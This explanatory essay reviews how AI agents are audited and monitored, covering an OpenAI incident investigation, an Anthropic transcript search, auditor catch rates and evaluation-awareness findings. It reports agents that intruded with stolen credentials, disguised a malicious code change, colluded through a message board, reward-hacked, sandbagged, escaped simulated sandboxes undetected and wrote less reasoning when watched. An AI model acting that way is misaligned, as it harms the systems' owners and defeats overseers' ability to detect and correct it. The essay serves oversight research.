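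Some results were easy to check. The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and searching for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

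The investigators had no such test for claims about what the agents were thinking. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check claims by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

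### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The most obvious is that the analysis agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, under an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker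 had approval from "the board" and might also have had the code owner's approval. The board was the message board where the attacking agents talked to one another, so its approval came from other attackers.

The second opinion made the account worse, even though it came from a separate agent that had no part in the attack. Self-attribution bias, which makes a model lenient towards actions in its own conversation, is therefore unlikely to be the cause. A preference for its own model's work would not be enough to explain the result either, since most of the transcripts came from a different model. An analyst reading a long transcript may be influenced by the attacking agent's justifications for its own actions. Removing that agent's reasoning from the transcript would prevent this, but would also remove much of the evidence about what the agent intended.

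The investigators had no protection against a deceptive analyst. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined other agents in out-of-bounds activity, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about it could make collusion more salient to the analysis agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have. If the analysis contained ten lies and they had a 10% chance of noticing each one, there would be a 35% chance that they noticed none.

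Wijk and colleagues reply that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available, which is hard to dispute given the volume of evidence. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Changing the instructions helped somewhat. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic, but using one would have meant giving it OpenAI's confidential transcripts, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning.

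A case report like this one can show that a failure happens in real work, on material far longer than any experiment has used, but not how often it happens, because the investigators know only about the errors they caught. They also didn't run a second model over the same transcripts, so it's unclear whether the sympathy is specific to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Transcripts that the search never reached

An audit can also fail because it leaves out transcripts that should have been judged. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests, relying on AI agents because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access.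 Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in that set.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

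Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents. Claude also did not review the 98% of transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

### Auditors tested on labelled transcripts

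Hall and Thompson used METR's labelled MALT transcripts, so they could measure how accurately auditors flag misbehaviour, which the investigators at OpenAI could not. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors. An auditor that flags more transcripts catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms, so they compared the auditors when each flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

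The gap between the reward-hacking and sandbagging results may come partly from what the transcripts contain. When o3 tampered with its grading, it described the trick in its written reasoning, and every auditor recognised this as reward hacking. Most of the staged sandbagging transcripts didn't include the instruction to sabotage, which was the most obvious clue.

How useful an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate is in practice depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose an overseer has 10,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of those 100 transcripts and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of its flags are correct.

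| Share of transcripts that are bad | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |

A second auditor could reduce the false alarms. Suppose it were as good as the first and its errors were independent of the first's. If it reviewed the 575 flagged transcripts, 64 real cases and about 25 false alarms would remain, but missed cases would rise from 20 to 36. If the two auditors shared errors, the second would dismiss fewer real cases but confirm more false alarms.

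Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the ones they could test are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If people read 100 of the 575 flagged transcripts and found 14 bad ones, they could estimate that about 80 of the 575 are bad. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 bad transcripts in total. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number is probably between 60 and 160. If people instead read 100 transcripts at random without an auditor, they would expect to find one bad one, and the true number could then plausibly be anything from 20 to more than 500.

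This saves more human effort than the factor of two that Dorner and colleagues' theorem allows, because people choose which transcripts to read and take the catch rate from an earlier test. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as that catch rate, which for sandbagging comes mostly from staged cases.

Without the human reading, the estimate would also depend on the false-alarm rate. If the overseer assumed a rate of 5% and the real rate were 4.5%, an estimated frequency of 1% would correspond to a true frequency of 1.7%.

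The auditor missed 20 transcripts among the 9,425 it did not flag, about one in 470, and people would have to read nearly all 9,425 to find all 20. Missing them may not matter to someone comparing two versions of a model, but it matters a great deal if one of them shows an agent sabotaging safety research.

Hall and Thompson mainly studied whether models can audit at all. They have only begun to study whether a model is fair when it audits other models from its own company, the question that the investigation at OpenAI raised.

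### Models that suspect a test

MALT's transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, which current monitoring relies on heavily. According to AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

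凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model managed problems that would take such a student six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would see less of how such a model reached its answers.

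In another test, models tried to escape the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the rest, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. About 16% of all its runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

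In 96% of runs of a pre-release alignment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to measure a judge. A model that considers the possibility may not believe it, and may behave the same whether or not it does. But in earlier sabotage tests, AISI had also found that every model it examined could, when asked, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use.

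Calibration questions are reliable only if the judge treats them like real work. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flaws when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 96% of calibration questions but only 10% of real tasks, it will catch about 89% of flaws in the 
calibration questions and 63% in real tasks. Of 200 calibration questions, only eight would measure how the judge performs when it doesn't suspect a test, and a score of five out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 86%.

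These numbers are invented. The 96% comes from a test of how a model behaves, so an ordinary request to find bugs may arouse much less suspicion. A judge that can't see a flaw will miss it whether or not it suspects a test. Calibration questions should therefore reveal many limits of ability, but they are much weaker evidence that a judge will make the same effort, or be as honest, when it thinks nobody is checking.

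It is harder to establish whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations examined audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice. The judge scored it as having done so in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test would look safer than it is, but one that treats the stakes as imaginary could look less safe than it is.

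According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. However, it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal activations, to counter the models' awareness of being tested. With this access, which only the developer can grant, evaluators could look for signs of awareness that don't appear in a model's written output, or alter the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

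### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers have often had to rely on what a company chose to write. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review for METR, based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

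Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

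Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model asked to criticise the argument for its own safety may raise useful objections, but its approval should carry little weight, for the same reason that a system's approval of its own code should carry little weight.

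METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the same report. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment.

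In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff began work on these terms in October. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

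Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is much of a check. Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR is also small, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Money is less of a problem, since METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. The need for continued access is a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would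 not have to worry about being invited back.

Embedding evaluators can still improve the evidence a judge sees. The investigators at OpenAI began with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out what was missing, the company provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. At Anthropic, just preparing transcripts for METR exposed a gap in the company's own search.

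None of this provides a more capable judge. If six evaluators spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, they would need almost 13 years, so they will have to use AI for most of the reading. The strongest models available to them may well be Anthropic's own. Outsiders who choose the instructions, draw their own samples and publish what they find can prevent a company from presenting only the favourable results, but they can't correct a blind spot that the auditing model shares with the model it audits unless they have another way to notice it.

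*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written a month after the report on the OpenAI incident, argues that research on how AI systems might escape human control lacks the standard claims and settled methods that auditors normally rely on. Even an evaluator with complete access would therefore have to decide what to measure. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

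Some kinds of access would let evaluators rely less on any judge's reading of a transcript. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants after a serious incident, including being able to run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests training without parts of the original data to see whether the behaviour changes. If an analysis agent attributes an attack to an impossible task, investigators who can run the model could give it a possible task and count how often it still attacks. This could disprove the explanation even if every available analyst found it convincing.
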